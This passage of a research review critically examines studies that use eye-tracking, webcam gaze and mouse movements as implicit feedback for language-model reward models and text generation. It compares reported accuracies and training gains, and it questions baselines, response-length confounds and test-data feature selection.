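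A more serious problem is the choice of baseline. Galliamov and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues' experiments but omit the comparison that those experiments make necessary. Chan and colleagues tested both dividing the reward equally among tokens and their own method, which divides it using the attention weights in the reward model's last layer. These weights show how strongly the model draws on each token when it computes the score, and they require almost no extra computation. The table gives the average reward during training, which rises when a model learns faster or reaches a higher level.

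| Task | All at the end | Equal division | Division by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (GPT-J) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue (OpenLLaMA) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, the equal division produced 86% of the improvement that attention did, although it contains no information about which tokens matter. It made no difference for summaries and lowered the average reward for film reviews. When Chan and colleagues required longer film reviews, ordinary PPO became increasingly unstable, but training with any of the divided rewards remained stable. An equal division therefore seems to help mainly with long responses, which chatbots often write.

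Dividing the reward by attention worked better than dividing it equally in all three tasks, though only slightly better in dialogue. In the film-review task, it reached ordinary PPO's best average reward in fewer than half the steps. In dialogue, an automatic judge preferred the resulting model's responses to ordinary PPO's 69% of the time.

Galliamov and colleagues have not shown that gaze beats either alternative. Their first experiment used the same family of language models, dialogue dataset and search for training settings as Chan and colleagues' third task, so testing an equal division too would have required only a small change. Until someone does this, the simplest explanation for GazeDistrib's speed is that it divided the reward, regardless of how. Chan and colleagues had found that dividing the reward made the value model's job much easier. The results with GRPO, which has no value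 model, fit this explanation, because the speed-up there was only about 1.3 times.

That explanation does not apply to GazeRM, which converged faster even though it gave the whole reward at the end. Its scores may have been more useful for training. They may also have been larger, which would weaken the penalty for moving away from the reference model, relative to the reward, and let the policy change faster. A fair test would compare GazeRM with the same reward model without gaze, trained on the same pairs and with its scores matched in scale.

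There are also better ways to divide a reward among tokens without gaze. *RED* uses the reward model's internal representations to estimate how much each token contributed to the score. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, this improved PPO training compared with giving every token equal credit. The estimates come from the model that produced the score, so they are more directly related to it than the time people spent reading newspapers or a novel.

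GazeDistrib also ignores spillover from one word to the next. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes spreading each token's gaze features over neighbouring tokens, by different amounts before and after it. This changes the input to a reward model like GazeReward, not how the reward is divided, but the same correction might make sense for GazeDistrib.

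### Steering text toward easier or harder reading

Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, left the language model's weights alone and used gaze while the model was writing. At each step, the language model proposes possible continuations, and a gaze predictor estimates how long people would take to read each one. The method adds the two:

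score = log-probability of the text so far + w · predicted reading time of the text so far

It uses beam search, keeping the eight best candidates at each step, so it can abandon a continuation that turns out badly. A negative w favours words that people read quickly, a positive w favours words they read slowly, and zero switches the gaze predictor off.

For example, suppose the next word could be "second", with a log-probability of −1.6, or "runner-up", with −1.2. Their predicted reading times are −0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations from the average. Without gaze, "runner-up" scores higher. With w at −2, the scores are −1.0 for "second" and −2.2 for "runner-up", so the word that is easier to read scores higher.

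The gaze predictor is a version of GPT-2 that Säuberli and colleagues trained on EMTeC, a corpus of eye movements from 107 native English speakers reading texts by language models. EMTeC therefore matches this use much better than the older corpora. The predictor explained 35.5% of the variance in gaze duration on held-out texts. A linear regression on the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it explained 31.4%, so here too the neural network added little.

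Säuberli and colleagues had the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 write short stories from six prompts, with w set to −2, 0 and 2. Larger positive values produced fewer but longer and rarer words. When w was above 3 or below −3, the text often became repetitive, and at 5 one story broke down into a long chain of hyphenated words. This is a small example of the earlier worry about rewarding long reading times.

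They then used a laboratory eye tracker to record the eye movements of 12 native speakers and 12 advanced learners. Each person read six stories, two for each value of w, and answered a comprehension question after each story. The table gives the estimated gaze duration per word for unsteered stories and how much steering changed it. The estimates in the last two rows control for each word's length and prevalence (the share of native speakers who know it).

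| | Native speakers (ms) | Non-native speakers (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered stories | 90.1 | 129.9 |
| Steered toward slow reading | +30.3 | +47.7 |
| Steered toward fast reading | −11.4 | −13.4 |
| Slow, same word length and prevalence | −0.1 | +8.1 |
| Fast, same word length and prevalence | −0.7 | +0.1 |

Steering worked in both directions, but it slowed readers by about a third and sped them up by only 10% to 13%. Säuberli and colleagues point out that text can always be made harder, but there is a limit to how easy it can get. The predictor also worked on new readers and new stories. Its predictions for single words correlated at 0.55 with native speakers' gaze durations and at 0.59 with those of non-native speakers, compared with 0.60 on held-out data from EMTeC.

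For native speakers, word length and prevalence explain the whole effect. Choosing shorter and better-known words is still a good way to make a text easier, but it may not require a gaze predictor. Säuberli and colleagues did not compare their method with a simple penalty on long and rare words, or with asking the language model to write more simply. The extra 8.1 milliseconds for non-native speakers might come from unknown words, because the prevalence figures describe native speakers' vocabulary. Their statistical model also accounts for differences between readers but not between stories, so with six stories per setting, the reported intervals are probably too narrow.

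### Why reading ease is a better target than preference

When the goal is easy text, there is little doubt about whether longer reading time should raise or lower the reward. A word that takes longer to read is usually harder, whether or not the reader likes it, so a method can penalize the extra time.

Researchers can also check the result with the same instrument. Säuberli and colleagues predicted that people would read some stories faster, then recorded people reading them. In a second check, average difficulty ratings rose with w in both groups. Preference experiments lack the first check, because a recording of someone reading a response for 30 seconds doesn't show whether they liked it.

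Predicted gaze is also easier to justify here, because a teacher choosing a text for a class wants to know how hard it is for a typical learner, and a gaze predictor estimates that kind of average. Preferences depend much more on who asked the question and why.

Gaze duration is an incomplete measure even of reading ease. It mainly reflects individual words, and a text made of short, common words can still have confusing sentences or a badly organised argument. Go-past time and rereading would capture more of these problems, but Säuberli and colleagues' predictor was substantially worse at predicting go-past time. They also did not test people with reading difficulties, who would benefit most from easier text.

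Säuberli and colleagues also asked readers to rate how interesting each story was. These ratings hardly changed with w, even though readers took about a third longer per word on the slow stories than on the unsteered ones. With 24 readers and a four-point scale, the study could have missed a small effect. Still, if longer reading times were a good general sign of either liking or disliking a text, a slowdown this large should have changed the ratings.

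## Recordings of people comparing model responses, 2025 to 2026

From March 2025, several groups recorded people judging pairs of responses or images, which the 2024 experiments had not done. In one dataset, readers spent more time per word on the rejected response, and in another they returned more often to the chosen one, so the results don't support a simple rule that people look longer at what they prefer.

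### Reading times for chosen and rejected responses

Three of the researchers who built GazeReward also worked on the first of these datasets, OASST-ETC. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 people who had at least a master's degree taught in English. They used 360 prompts from OASST1, each with its two most distinct responses. OASST1's volunteers wrote these 720 responses, although the paper's abstract describes them as generated by language models.

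The researchers divided the prompts into eight sets of 45 and gave each set to three people. Participants saw each prompt first and could skip up to 15 if they knew too little about the subject. They then read and rated one response, did the same for the other, and chose between them. The responses appeared one at a time, so the recordings contain no glances between them. The eye tracker logged gaze position every 17 milliseconds, and software assigned each fixation to the nearest word.

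All three measures the researchers compared were higher for rejected responses. The table gives Cohen's d, which is the average difference between paired responses divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Values around 0.2 count as small.

| Measure per word | All 326 pairs | 107 pairs read by all three people |
|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| First fixation duration | 0.18 | 0.20 |
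| Number of fixations | 0.17 | 0.25 |

All six differences are statistically significant. The 107 pairs that the paper calls "unanimous" appear to be those that all three participants read, not those where all three preferred the same response. The figure captions describe them this way, and the number fits. If each person skipped a random third of the 360 prompts, all three would read about 8 in 27 of them, or about 107.

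"Chosen" and "rejected" refer to how the OASST1 volunteers had ranked the responses, not to which one the person in front of the eye tracker preferred. Readers preferred the "chosen" response in only 58% of trials overall, and in only 42% in one group of three readers.

This makes it unlikely that the readers' own choices caused the difference. If they had, the 42% of opposite cases would have cancelled most of the effect, leaving 16% of it (58 minus 42). The true effect would then have to be about six times the recorded one, or more than a full standard deviation. Something in the texts, such as clumsy wording or length, is a likelier cause. Gaze predicted from the text showed a weaker version of the same difference in reading time, which also points to the texts. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded their participants' own choices but did not compare reading times by them.

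They also measured skin conductance, which rises when people are aroused. It averaged 3.06 microsiemens for chosen responses and 3.05 for rejected ones.

### Reading time and transformer attention

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also tested whether people spend the longest reading the words that receive the most attention in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. For each response, they ranked the words by reading time and by attention received, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They did this for 17 models, including three reward models, and presented the correlations in charts.

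BERT and RoBERTa, which process text in both directions, matched human reading better than the Llama and Mistral models, which use only earlier words. The match was best in the first layer of BERT and RoBERTa but in the middle and upper layers of most of the other models. Total reading time and number of fixations correlated with attention more strongly than first fixation duration did. The models that use only earlier words showed clearer differences between chosen and rejected responses. Their correlations were generally stronger for chosen responses, whereas some versions of BERT had stronger correlations for rejected ones.

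The plain version of Llama 3.1 generally matched human reading better than the version tuned to follow instructions or the reward model built on it. This is evidence against the idea that a model that attends like a person also judges like one. The reward models matched human reading better when they received the prompt along with the response, as the human readers had.

Word length could produce much of the correlation. In this dataset, word length had a correlation of 0.43 with total reading time. Long words also have more tokens, and the researchers added up the attention to each word's tokens, so long words would tend to rank high in both reading time and attention even if people and models had nothing else in common. The researchers also picked the best-matching layer of each model, which raises the correlations further. A comparison among words of equal length would be more informative.

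### Re-reading and skipping in PreferRead

For PreferRead, de Langis and colleagues recruited 300 native English speakers online and paid each $3 to judge ten pairs of responses. The 1,000 pairs came from the "helpful" part of HH-RLHF, and three people judged each pair. The prompt and both responses appeared together on a blurred page, and annotators uncovered the text with the mouse, as described in the first section.

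The researchers counted a section as re-read if an annotator left it for another section and later came back. They ignored visits shorter than a second, which excluded most cases where the pointer crossed a response on its way elsewhere.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Re-read | 38.4% | 25.4% |
| Words skipped | 15.6 | 21.7 |

Annotators re-read at least one section in 54% of trials and went back to the prompt in 26.1%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% finished on the response they chose. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting. The experiment that forced people to look at faces suggests that the last response an undecided person looks at may instead gain a slight advantage. Mouse records alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

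Most of the skipped words were near the end of a response, especially a rejected one. Annotators apparently often decided partway through and didn't finish the response they had ruled out. This is compatible with the longer reading times for rejected responses in OASST-ETC, since a reader can struggle with a bad response before giving up on it. But it means that a bad response could either raise or lower the total time spent on it.

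A word counted as covered if the annotator held the pointer on it for at least 160 milliseconds. Annotators covered only 55% of the words in the responses, which leaves roughly 60 uncovered in a response of about 136 words. That is three or four times the number of skipped words in the table, so skipped words must be defined more narrowly, perhaps as words that the pointer never touched.

### A reward model with recorded gaze

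*Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 39 language model responses, averaging about 65 words, from MT-Bench, a public dataset of chatbot responses with human preference labels. The researchers recorded the eye movements of 38 students, none of them native English speakers, who each read 15 pairs of responses. The students read one response after the other, then saw both together and rated their preference on a five-point scale. After removing faulty recordings, the researchers published the remaining 487 readings of pairs as the GREAT dataset.

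He and colleagues first tested whether gaze was related to the MT-Bench labels, which other people had provided. Texts with better labels had shorter total fixation times, more backward saccades and longer dwell times per pixel. They had predicted shorter dwell times per pixel for better texts, reasoning that good writing is easier to read, yet they describe the opposite result as support for that hypothesis. Either direction can sound plausible afterwards, which is the sign problem described in the section on reading research.

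The statistical evidence is also weaker than the very small p-values suggest. The analysis accounts for differences between readers and between the language models that wrote the texts, but not between the texts themselves. The 974 readings covered only 39 texts, so an unusual layout or topic in a few texts could affect dozens of readings. On held-out readings, gaze explained 8.2% of the variance in the labels, the text's improbability under a language model explained 9.2%, and the two together explained 12.5%.

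He and colleagues then trained a small reward model to predict the students' own preferences. Its inputs were text processed by LLaMA, with fixed weights, and the three gaze measures. For strong preferences, the text-only baseline was 60.1% accurate. Adding gaze raised accuracy to between 63.2% and 63.9%, depending on the combination of measures.

This is a more direct test of gaze as implicit feedback than GazeReward, because the measures came from the person whose preference the model had to predict, but the gain is fragile. Strong preferences made up about 30% of the data, roughly 146 pairs, so the largest gain of 3.8 points amounts to five or six pairs. Two of the four combinations passed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.039 and 0.046), but the paper reports no correction for testing four. When training and testing also included weak preferences and ties, accuracy rose by at most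 1.2 points, from 50.5% to 51.7%. The paper also does not say whether the training data included other people's readings of a test text.

### Quality, choice and certainty

Gaze could differ between two responses because one is better written, because the reader is coming to prefer one, or because the reader cannot decide. If gaze reflects quality, it could help score any response during training, even for a new reader. If it reflects the reader's choice, it could replace the preference label, but only for that reader and that pair. If it reflects indecision, it wouldn't show which response is better, but it could determine how much weight to give the label.

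The comparison in OASST-ETC mostly concerns the quality of the responses, because the preference labels came from people other than the readers. PreferRead sorts its records by each annotator's own choice, which mixes the effects of quality and choice. Pairs on which annotators disagreed could separate the two. When one annotator chooses A and another chooses B, re-reading depends on the text if both re-read A, and on the choice if each re-reads the response they chose. PreferRead has many such pairs. Its Krippendorff's alpha is 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so two annotators chose the same response only about 62% of the time.

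The clearest evidence about choice comes from images, which people can compare at a glance. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people a prompt with two AI-generated images side by side. Each person judged 60 pairs and rated their confidence after every choice. Participants divided their gaze about evenly until the last second before the key press, then shifted toward the image they chose, as people did when choosing between faces in a 2003 study. At the moment of decision, they spent about 80% of their looking time on the chosen image. Over the whole trial, they looked at it only slightly longer than the other image, for 2.30 seconds compared with 2.13.

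This late shift was about as strong in doubtful choices as in confident ones. But people switched between the images more often when they had low confidence (0.38 times per second) than when they had high confidence (0.31 times per second). Papadopoulos and colleagues could tell high-confidence trials from the rest with 66.1% accuracy using only the number of switches, compared with 58.1% using response time and 55.0% by always guessing the more common answer.

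PreferRead offers indirect evidence that something similar happens with text. Annotators who went back and forth between the responses disagreed with each other more often, and so did slower readers. Pairs of annotators who disagreed averaged 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for pairs who agreed. If every pairing of annotators entered the test, the difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to identify a doubtful label. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of doubt, since two people can both be sure of opposite answers.

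Although re-reading in general was more common among annotators who agreed, de Langis and colleagues suggest that annotators who re-read repeatedly could be flagged for low confidence. Their results support flagging only those who go back and forth between the two responses, which happened in about 18% of trials.

People also tend to take longer to choose between options that are closer together. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reports a visual comparison task in which the experimenter controlled the true difference between the options. People took 2.2 seconds on average when there was no difference and 1.4 seconds when it was largest. Their choices carried practically no information about the size of the difference. Response time carried more, but only 0.035 bits per trial, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. A single response time is therefore a very poor measure of the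 difference, although averages over many annotators could be useful.

In some of the simulated data in *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning how strong preferences are, response time depends only on the absolute difference between the values of the two options. The expected time is the same whether A is better than B by two points or B is better than A by two. Response times alone therefore can't show which option is better, but combined with a label identifying the better one, they could show by how much.

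Using recorded gaze to weight preference labels seems its most promising use, because the label already shows which response the annotator preferred. Developers could multiply the loss for each pair by a weight that falls as the annotator's gaze switches more often between the responses. Papadopoulos and colleagues propose this kind of weighting, but they did not train a reward model. The weighting could also weaken training, because the pairs that make people hesitate may be the close cases from which a reward model has most to learn. The data used by He and colleagues included ratings of both weak and strong preferences, which would have suited a test with text, but they did not examine whether gaze distinguished the two.

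### From an average difference to a prediction

A difference between chosen and rejected responses can be real and still be of little help with a new pair. The re-reading rates in PreferRead illustrate this. Suppose someone sees only the mouse record and guesses that the annotator chose whichever response they re-read, tossing a coin if they re-read both or neither. The guesses would be right in

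50% + (38.4% − 25.4%) / 2 = 56.5%

of cases, however often annotators re-read both. For Cohen's d the conversion is similar. If the differences between paired responses follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that the rejected response has the longer reading time per word in about 58% of pairs.

| Rule for guessing the chosen option | Accuracy | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Text re-read by the annotator, de Langis and colleagues | 56.5% | Calculated from the re-reading rates |
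| Text with less reading time per word, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | About 58% | Estimated from d |
| Image, all gaze measures except the last fixation, Papadopoulos and colleagues | 67.6% | Tested on new participants |
| Image fixated last, Papadopoulos and colleagues | 76% | Tested on new participants |

For reading time in OASST-ETC, p is below 0.01, but this only means that an average difference of zero is unlikely. With enough pairs, even a rule that is right 51% of the time would produce a tiny p-value.

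The two estimates for text are also optimistic, because they come from the same data in which the researchers found the difference, and new readers have different habits. Most annotators in PreferRead re-read in some of their trials but not all, and how often varied a lot from person to person. A slow reader will have long reading times on everything, so a threshold that works for one person can fail for another. Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training on some participants and testing on others.

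The image results are of limited use because of their timing. The last fixation alone predicted the choice as well as all the gaze measures together, but it comes just before the person presses the key, when collecting the label itself takes no extra effort. Papadopoulos and colleagues draw the same conclusion and say it is premature to train a reward model on gaze alone.

A more basic obstacle is that chatbot users normally see one response at a time, so they cannot look back and forth between alternatives or look last at the one they prefer. The patterns that best reveal choice and doubt in these experiments come from comparing responses, and may therefore be available only where someone is already collecting labels.

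### Response length

Annotators often prefer the longer response in a pair, so a measure that grows with length can appear to reveal preference. Dividing reading time by the number of words doesn't fully remove the effect of length.

A hypothetical reader spends 250 milliseconds on every word, plus two seconds per response getting oriented and choosing a rating. A 40-word response takes 12 seconds, or 300 milliseconds per word, and an 80-word response takes 22 seconds, or 275 milliseconds per word. The longer response has a lower average even though the reader spent the same time reading each word. Skimming toward the end would widen the gap.

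In OASST-ETC, the chosen responses were longer and had less reading time per word. The reported effect of choice on word count is very large (d = 3.37), but it compares averages for each participant, which even out most of the variation between pairs. With 30 pairs per participant, it corresponds to a d of at least roughly 0.6 for a single pair. Guessing that the longer response was chosen would then be right about 73% of the time, compared with 58% for guessing from reading time per word. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report the difference in length but do not adjust the gaze comparison for it, so length may account for some or all of their result.

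The words in chosen responses were also slightly longer on average. This would increase reading time per word for those responses, so word length cannot explain why rejected responses had higher values.

Length is less likely to explain the findings from PreferRead, where chosen responses averaged 142 words and rejected ones 130. A longer response has more words to skip, yet annotators skipped fewer words of the response they chose. Annotators may also return to a longer text more often, and the one-second minimum is easier to reach in it. But a 9% difference in length could hardly explain why they re-read chosen responses 51% more often than rejected ones. De Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of items and gave all participants a similar amount to read, but neither step makes the two responses in a pair equally long. They report no analysis that controls for length. The average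 lengths also appear to be based on the original HH-RLHF labels, which their annotators matched only 59% of the time.

He and colleagues kept every text short enough to fit on one screen. This prevents scrolling, which Chang and colleagues allowed for long responses, but texts that fit on a screen can still differ greatly in length. Length particularly affects two of their main measures, total fixation time and improbability, because the first is summed over the whole text and the second over its tokens. Better texts had lower total fixation time but higher improbability. If length were the only cause, both should have changed in the same direction, so something else must be involved. But the analysis doesn't include word counts, so it is impossible to say how much of either result is due to length.

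The image experiment has no such problem, since neither image takes more reading than the other. For text, a fair test would first predict the choice from the word counts of both responses and then measure how much gaze data improves the prediction. Researchers could also repeat the comparisons using only pairs of nearly equal length. Both analyses are possible with existing recordings, because all three text datasets are public.

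## Webcam gaze against mouse movement as a reward signal, 2026

In June 2026, Chang and colleagues used recordings of people's gaze and mouse movements to train language models, which most earlier research on people comparing responses had not done. Their dataset, IFLLM, contains webcam gaze and mouse movements from people who asked chatbots questions on their own computers. Both signals helped predict which response a person preferred. But when the researchers trained language models on the predictions, mouse movement alone gave the largest improvement, and adding gaze made the improvement smaller.

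### Recording conversations at home

Participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They picked topics from a list of Wikipedia titles chosen to be familiar by name but not well known. For each topic, they asked at least three questions and spent at least 90 seconds. In the pairwise setting, two language models drawn at random from DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B answered side by side. Participants had to rate both responses and choose one before they could ask the next question. In the pointwise setting, a single model answered, and participants compared each response with the previous one.

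IFLLM has 1,336 records from 59 workers, 695 of them pairwise and 641 pointwise. Twenty-seven of the workers supplied 80% of the data. The paper calls the records tasks in some places and questions in others. They are probably questions, because each task has three or more questions, so 695 pairwise tasks would contain over 2,000 pairs of responses, and the reward model had only 695.

Chang and colleagues started with 83 workers. They flagged 39 who spent too little time looking at the responses or had not read far enough, then removed the 24 of those who also wrote weak summaries of their conversations. The remaining workers were probably more attentive than ordinary chatbot users.

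The website logged the positions of the gaze and the mouse about ten times a second, along with the character of text at each. IFLLM tracks gaze with WebGazer. *SearchGazer* (Papoutsaki, Laskey and Huang, 2017) describes an extension of WebGazer and reports an average error of 129 pixels, or about 4 centimetres on the screen. An error of that size makes it hard to tell which of several lines of ordinary text someone is reading, but seldom which of two side-by-side responses.

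The gaze data may also contain some information from the mouse. Workers calibrated WebGazer by clicking on eight buttons around the screen, and the software treated the position of each click as the point they were looking at. SearchGazer keeps learning from clicks during use, and it also treats the position of a moving pointer as the true gaze position for up to 200 milliseconds. Chang and colleagues don't say whether their version of WebGazer did the same, and according to Brown University's WebGazer page, the current software differs from the published descriptions. If their version did learn from the mouse during use, some of the agreement between gaze and mouse in IFLLM comes from the tracker itself.

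Chang and colleagues explain in the appendix that the instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to the places they were looking at. Ordinary users receive no such instruction, so IFLLM probably overstates how much their mouse movements would reveal.

### Predicting the choice from behaviour

Chang and colleagues reduced each comparison to roughly 140 features. Three are the lengths of the question and the two responses. Nearly all the others come in two versions, one for gaze and one for the mouse. They include the furthest character the worker reached in each response and the time spent on each response, excluding periods when the worker seemed to be typing or filling in ratings. The software also divided the time into 20 equal slices and recorded the average position in the response during each. The features don't include a count of return visits, but going back to the beginning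 of a response lowers the average position in the later slices.

A random forest then predicted the worker's choice. It consists of 100 decision trees, each of which applies a short series of tests to the features. Suppose a worker spends 24 seconds on the left response and finishes it, but spends 11 seconds on the right one and stops 40% of the way through. One tree might first check whether the left response got at least 5 seconds more than the right, and then whether the worker read less than half of the right one. If workers chose the left response in 70% of the training pairs with the same two results, the tree gives it a probability of 0.70. The forest averages the probabilities from all the trees, each grown from a different random sample of the pairs. Chang and colleagues call the forest a reward model, although it predicts a choice between two responses and does not score each one.

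They tested the forest with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the 695 pairs into five parts of 139. The forest trains on four parts and predicts the choices in the fifth, and this repeats until each part has been the test set once. The text-only comparison used ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT.

| Reward model | Input | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Text only | 55.5% ± 3.5 |
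| ModernBERT | Text, gaze and mouse | 59.0% ± 1.9 |
| Random forest | Gaze without mouse | 60.9% ± 1.3 |
| Random forest | Mouse without gaze | 62.7% ± 1.0 |
| Random forest | Gaze and mouse | 64.2% ± 1.0 |
| Random forest | Gaze and mouse, before feature selection | 60.7% ± 0.7 |

Models given only the text did poorly. A larger ModernBERT reached 55.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no training on these pairs, reached 53.0%. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the four chatbots rarely making errors that someone new to the topic would notice. Behaviour can add most when the text helps so little, so the gain of nearly 9 points over text may not carry over to pairs in which one response is plainly worse.

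That gain also combines two changes, one in the type of reward model and one in its input. The forest receives the lengths of the responses and the worker's behaviour, but not the words. The like-for-like comparison is between the two ModernBERT rows, where adding behaviour raised accuracy by 3.5 points, or 24 pairs. The paper has no forest that uses the text lengths alone, so it is unclear how much of the forest's accuracy depends on length. The forest gave response length little weight, but the furthest character reached also measures length whenever someone reads to the end.

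### Selecting features on the test data

Before cross-validation, Chang and colleagues trained a forest on all 695 pairs and kept the 50 features it weighted most heavily. The feature selection therefore used pairs that later served as test data, which can make accuracy look better than it would be on new pairs.

If all 140 features were coin tosses, the most predictive one would still typically match the workers' choices in about 55% of the 695 pairs, or in about 45%, which is just as useful because the prediction can be reversed. If researchers pick that feature and test it on the same pairs, it will appear to work about as well as ModernBERT did with the text. They can avoid this by repeating the selection in each round of cross-validation, using only the training data.

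The forest with all the features avoided the problem and reached 60.7% accuracy. Removing useless features can also legitimately improve a forest, so the accuracy on new pairs from the same workers is probably between 60.7% and 64.2%. The gaze-only and mouse-only forests started from the same 50 features, so their accuracy is probably too high as well.

Accuracy on new people could be lower still, because the forest may have learned the habits of workers who also appeared in the test data. Several pairs can come from one conversation, and the paper does not say that all of a worker's pairs were kept in the same part of the split. Adding as an input which of the five most active workers had made a comparison did not help, which is some evidence against this concern.

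The differences between the forests are small. Using both signals gained 1.5 points over the mouse alone, or about ten pairs. Even if those two forests disagreed on only 10% of the pairs, McNemar's test would give a z of 1.2, well below the threshold of about 2 for significance. The mouse forest got 12 more pairs right than the gaze forest. The order was the same in the pointwise setting, with 60.1% for gaze, 60.9% for the mouse and 62.9% for both, but that test had only 248 comparisons.

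### Training eight language models on the predictions

For DPO, Chang and colleagues used the reward model's predictions to label the chosen response in each pair. The predictions came from cross-validation, so no forest labeled a pair it had trained on. This gave them 556 pairs for training and 139 for validation.

The study used eight language models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate all the recorded responses, then trained for one pass over the preference pairs with rDPO, a variant of DPO that gives more weight to pairs where the reward model was confident. An extra term in the loss kept up the probability of the chosen response, because training without it had often made both responses less probable.

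For 300 questions from the pointwise setting, GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, then compared each model's responses from before and after preference training and scored both from 1 to 10. The table gives the average gain in score. The gains in the rows for single models are differences between rounded scores.

| Language model | Text only | Gaze without mouse | Mouse without gaze | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
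| GPT-2 XL | 0.33 | −0.01 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.04 | −0.14 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

According to the abstract, implicit feedback "nearly triples" the improvement, from 0.12 to 0.35 on a ten-point scale. Both improvements are small, and since the 0.12 has a standard error of 0.05, the ratio could easily be two or six. The judge preferred the model trained on mouse data in 53.5% of comparisons and the untrained version in 42.0%, and the rest were ties. A preference for long responses can't explain this, because training on mouse data made responses 11% shorter.

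The paper calculates its standard errors as if all 2,400 comparisons were independent, although they come from only eight models and 300 questions. A more cautious analysis treats each language model as one observation. In that analysis, mouse movement outperforms text for six of the eight models, by 0.23 on average (standard error 0.12), which is just short of the usual threshold for significance. It outperforms gaze for all eight, by 0.24 on average (standard error 0.04). The advantage over gaze is therefore better established than the advantage over text reported in the abstract. However, all eight models learned from the same set of labels, so another group of workers might produce a different result.

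The scores are also noisy. The OLMo model before preference training was the same in every comparison, but its average score varied between 4.23 and 4.62 depending on which trained version GPT-4.1 mini was comparing it with. OLMo's gain of 0.68, the largest in the table, is partly due to being measured against the lowest of these scores.

### Higher accuracy, smaller gains

Adding gaze to mouse data raised preference accuracy from 62.7% to 64.2% but lowered the average gain from 0.35 to 0.19. Chang and colleagues suggest that the forest with both signals overfitted to noise in the gaze data, which made the language models worse at writing longer responses.

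The results by response length partly support this. For short responses, the gains were almost the same, at 0.22 with the mouse alone and 0.20 with both. For medium responses they were 0.39 and 0.13, and for long ones 0.43 and 0.23. Adding gaze therefore reduced the gains mainly for medium and long responses, although the language models still improved a little there. Overfitting should also lower accuracy on held-out pairs, but accuracy went up. The feature selection may have hidden the overfitting, because noise in the gaze data could have affected which features were kept.

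The differences between the averages could be due to chance. The rise in accuracy amounts to ten pairs, and the mouse alone beat gaze and mouse together for only five of the eight language models.

Training on the workers' own choices for the same pairs improved the language models by only 0.11, less than a third of the improvement from the forest's predictions from mouse data, even though the choices match the workers' preferences by definition. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of confidence information. A worker's choice comes without a probability, so they had to use ordinary DPO for these labels, which treats a near tie like a clear win.

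This is plausible, and it fits the idea from the previous section that behaviour could show how much weight a label deserves. But the comparison changes both the labels and the training method. Chang and colleagues could have separated the two effects by training on the forest's labels with ordinary DPO, or by keeping the workers' choices and taking only the confidence from the forest, but they report neither test. Confidence alone is not enough, since the text-only and gaze-only labels also came with it and did no better than the workers' choices.

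Another possibility is that the forest removes some of the randomness in individual choices. A worker who hesitates between two good responses on an unfamiliar topic may choose almost at random. A forest trained on hundreds of comparisons will instead follow the general pattern, and its predictions may be closer to what most people would prefer.

### A small check with human judges

Chang and colleagues spent $270 on human judgements to check the scores from GPT-4.1 mini. They used Llama 3.2 3B's responses to 30 questions, before and after preference training, and two workers judged each comparison. The workers had to look up one claim from each response online before rating it. The check covered only two reward models, ModernBERT with text and the forest with both signals, and left out the mouse-only forest, which had produced the best results.

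After training with the forest's labels, overall quality rose by a statistically significant 0.38 points. Responses became more relevant and possibly more accurate, but slightly less informative. For the text-only labels, the paper reports a change of −0.41 in one table and −0.05 in another. The second table also lists −0.41, but as the result when workers compared the two responses directly, so the number is probably misplaced in the first table.

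The human judges and GPT-4.1 mini did not rank the two methods the same way. GPT-4.1 mini gave both an average gain of 0.47 on these 30 questions, and on all 300 it rated text-only training higher for Llama 3.2 3B (0.54 compared with 0.38). Chang and colleagues consider GPT-4.1 mini validated as a judge because its scores correlated with a worker's about as well as two workers' scores did with each other, but those correlations were only 0.25 to 0.50. With about 60 human judgements per method, the check gives some evidence that behaviour helped Llama 3.2 3B, but little reason to trust differences of 0.1 or 0.2 in GPT-4.1 mini's scores.

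### Scrolling and the position of the mouse

In IFLLM, the mouse followed the gaze closely for medium and long responses but only weakly for short ones. Chang and colleagues attribute this to scrolling. Each response appeared in a fixed-size text box, and readers had to move the pointer into the box and scroll to see any text that didn't fit.

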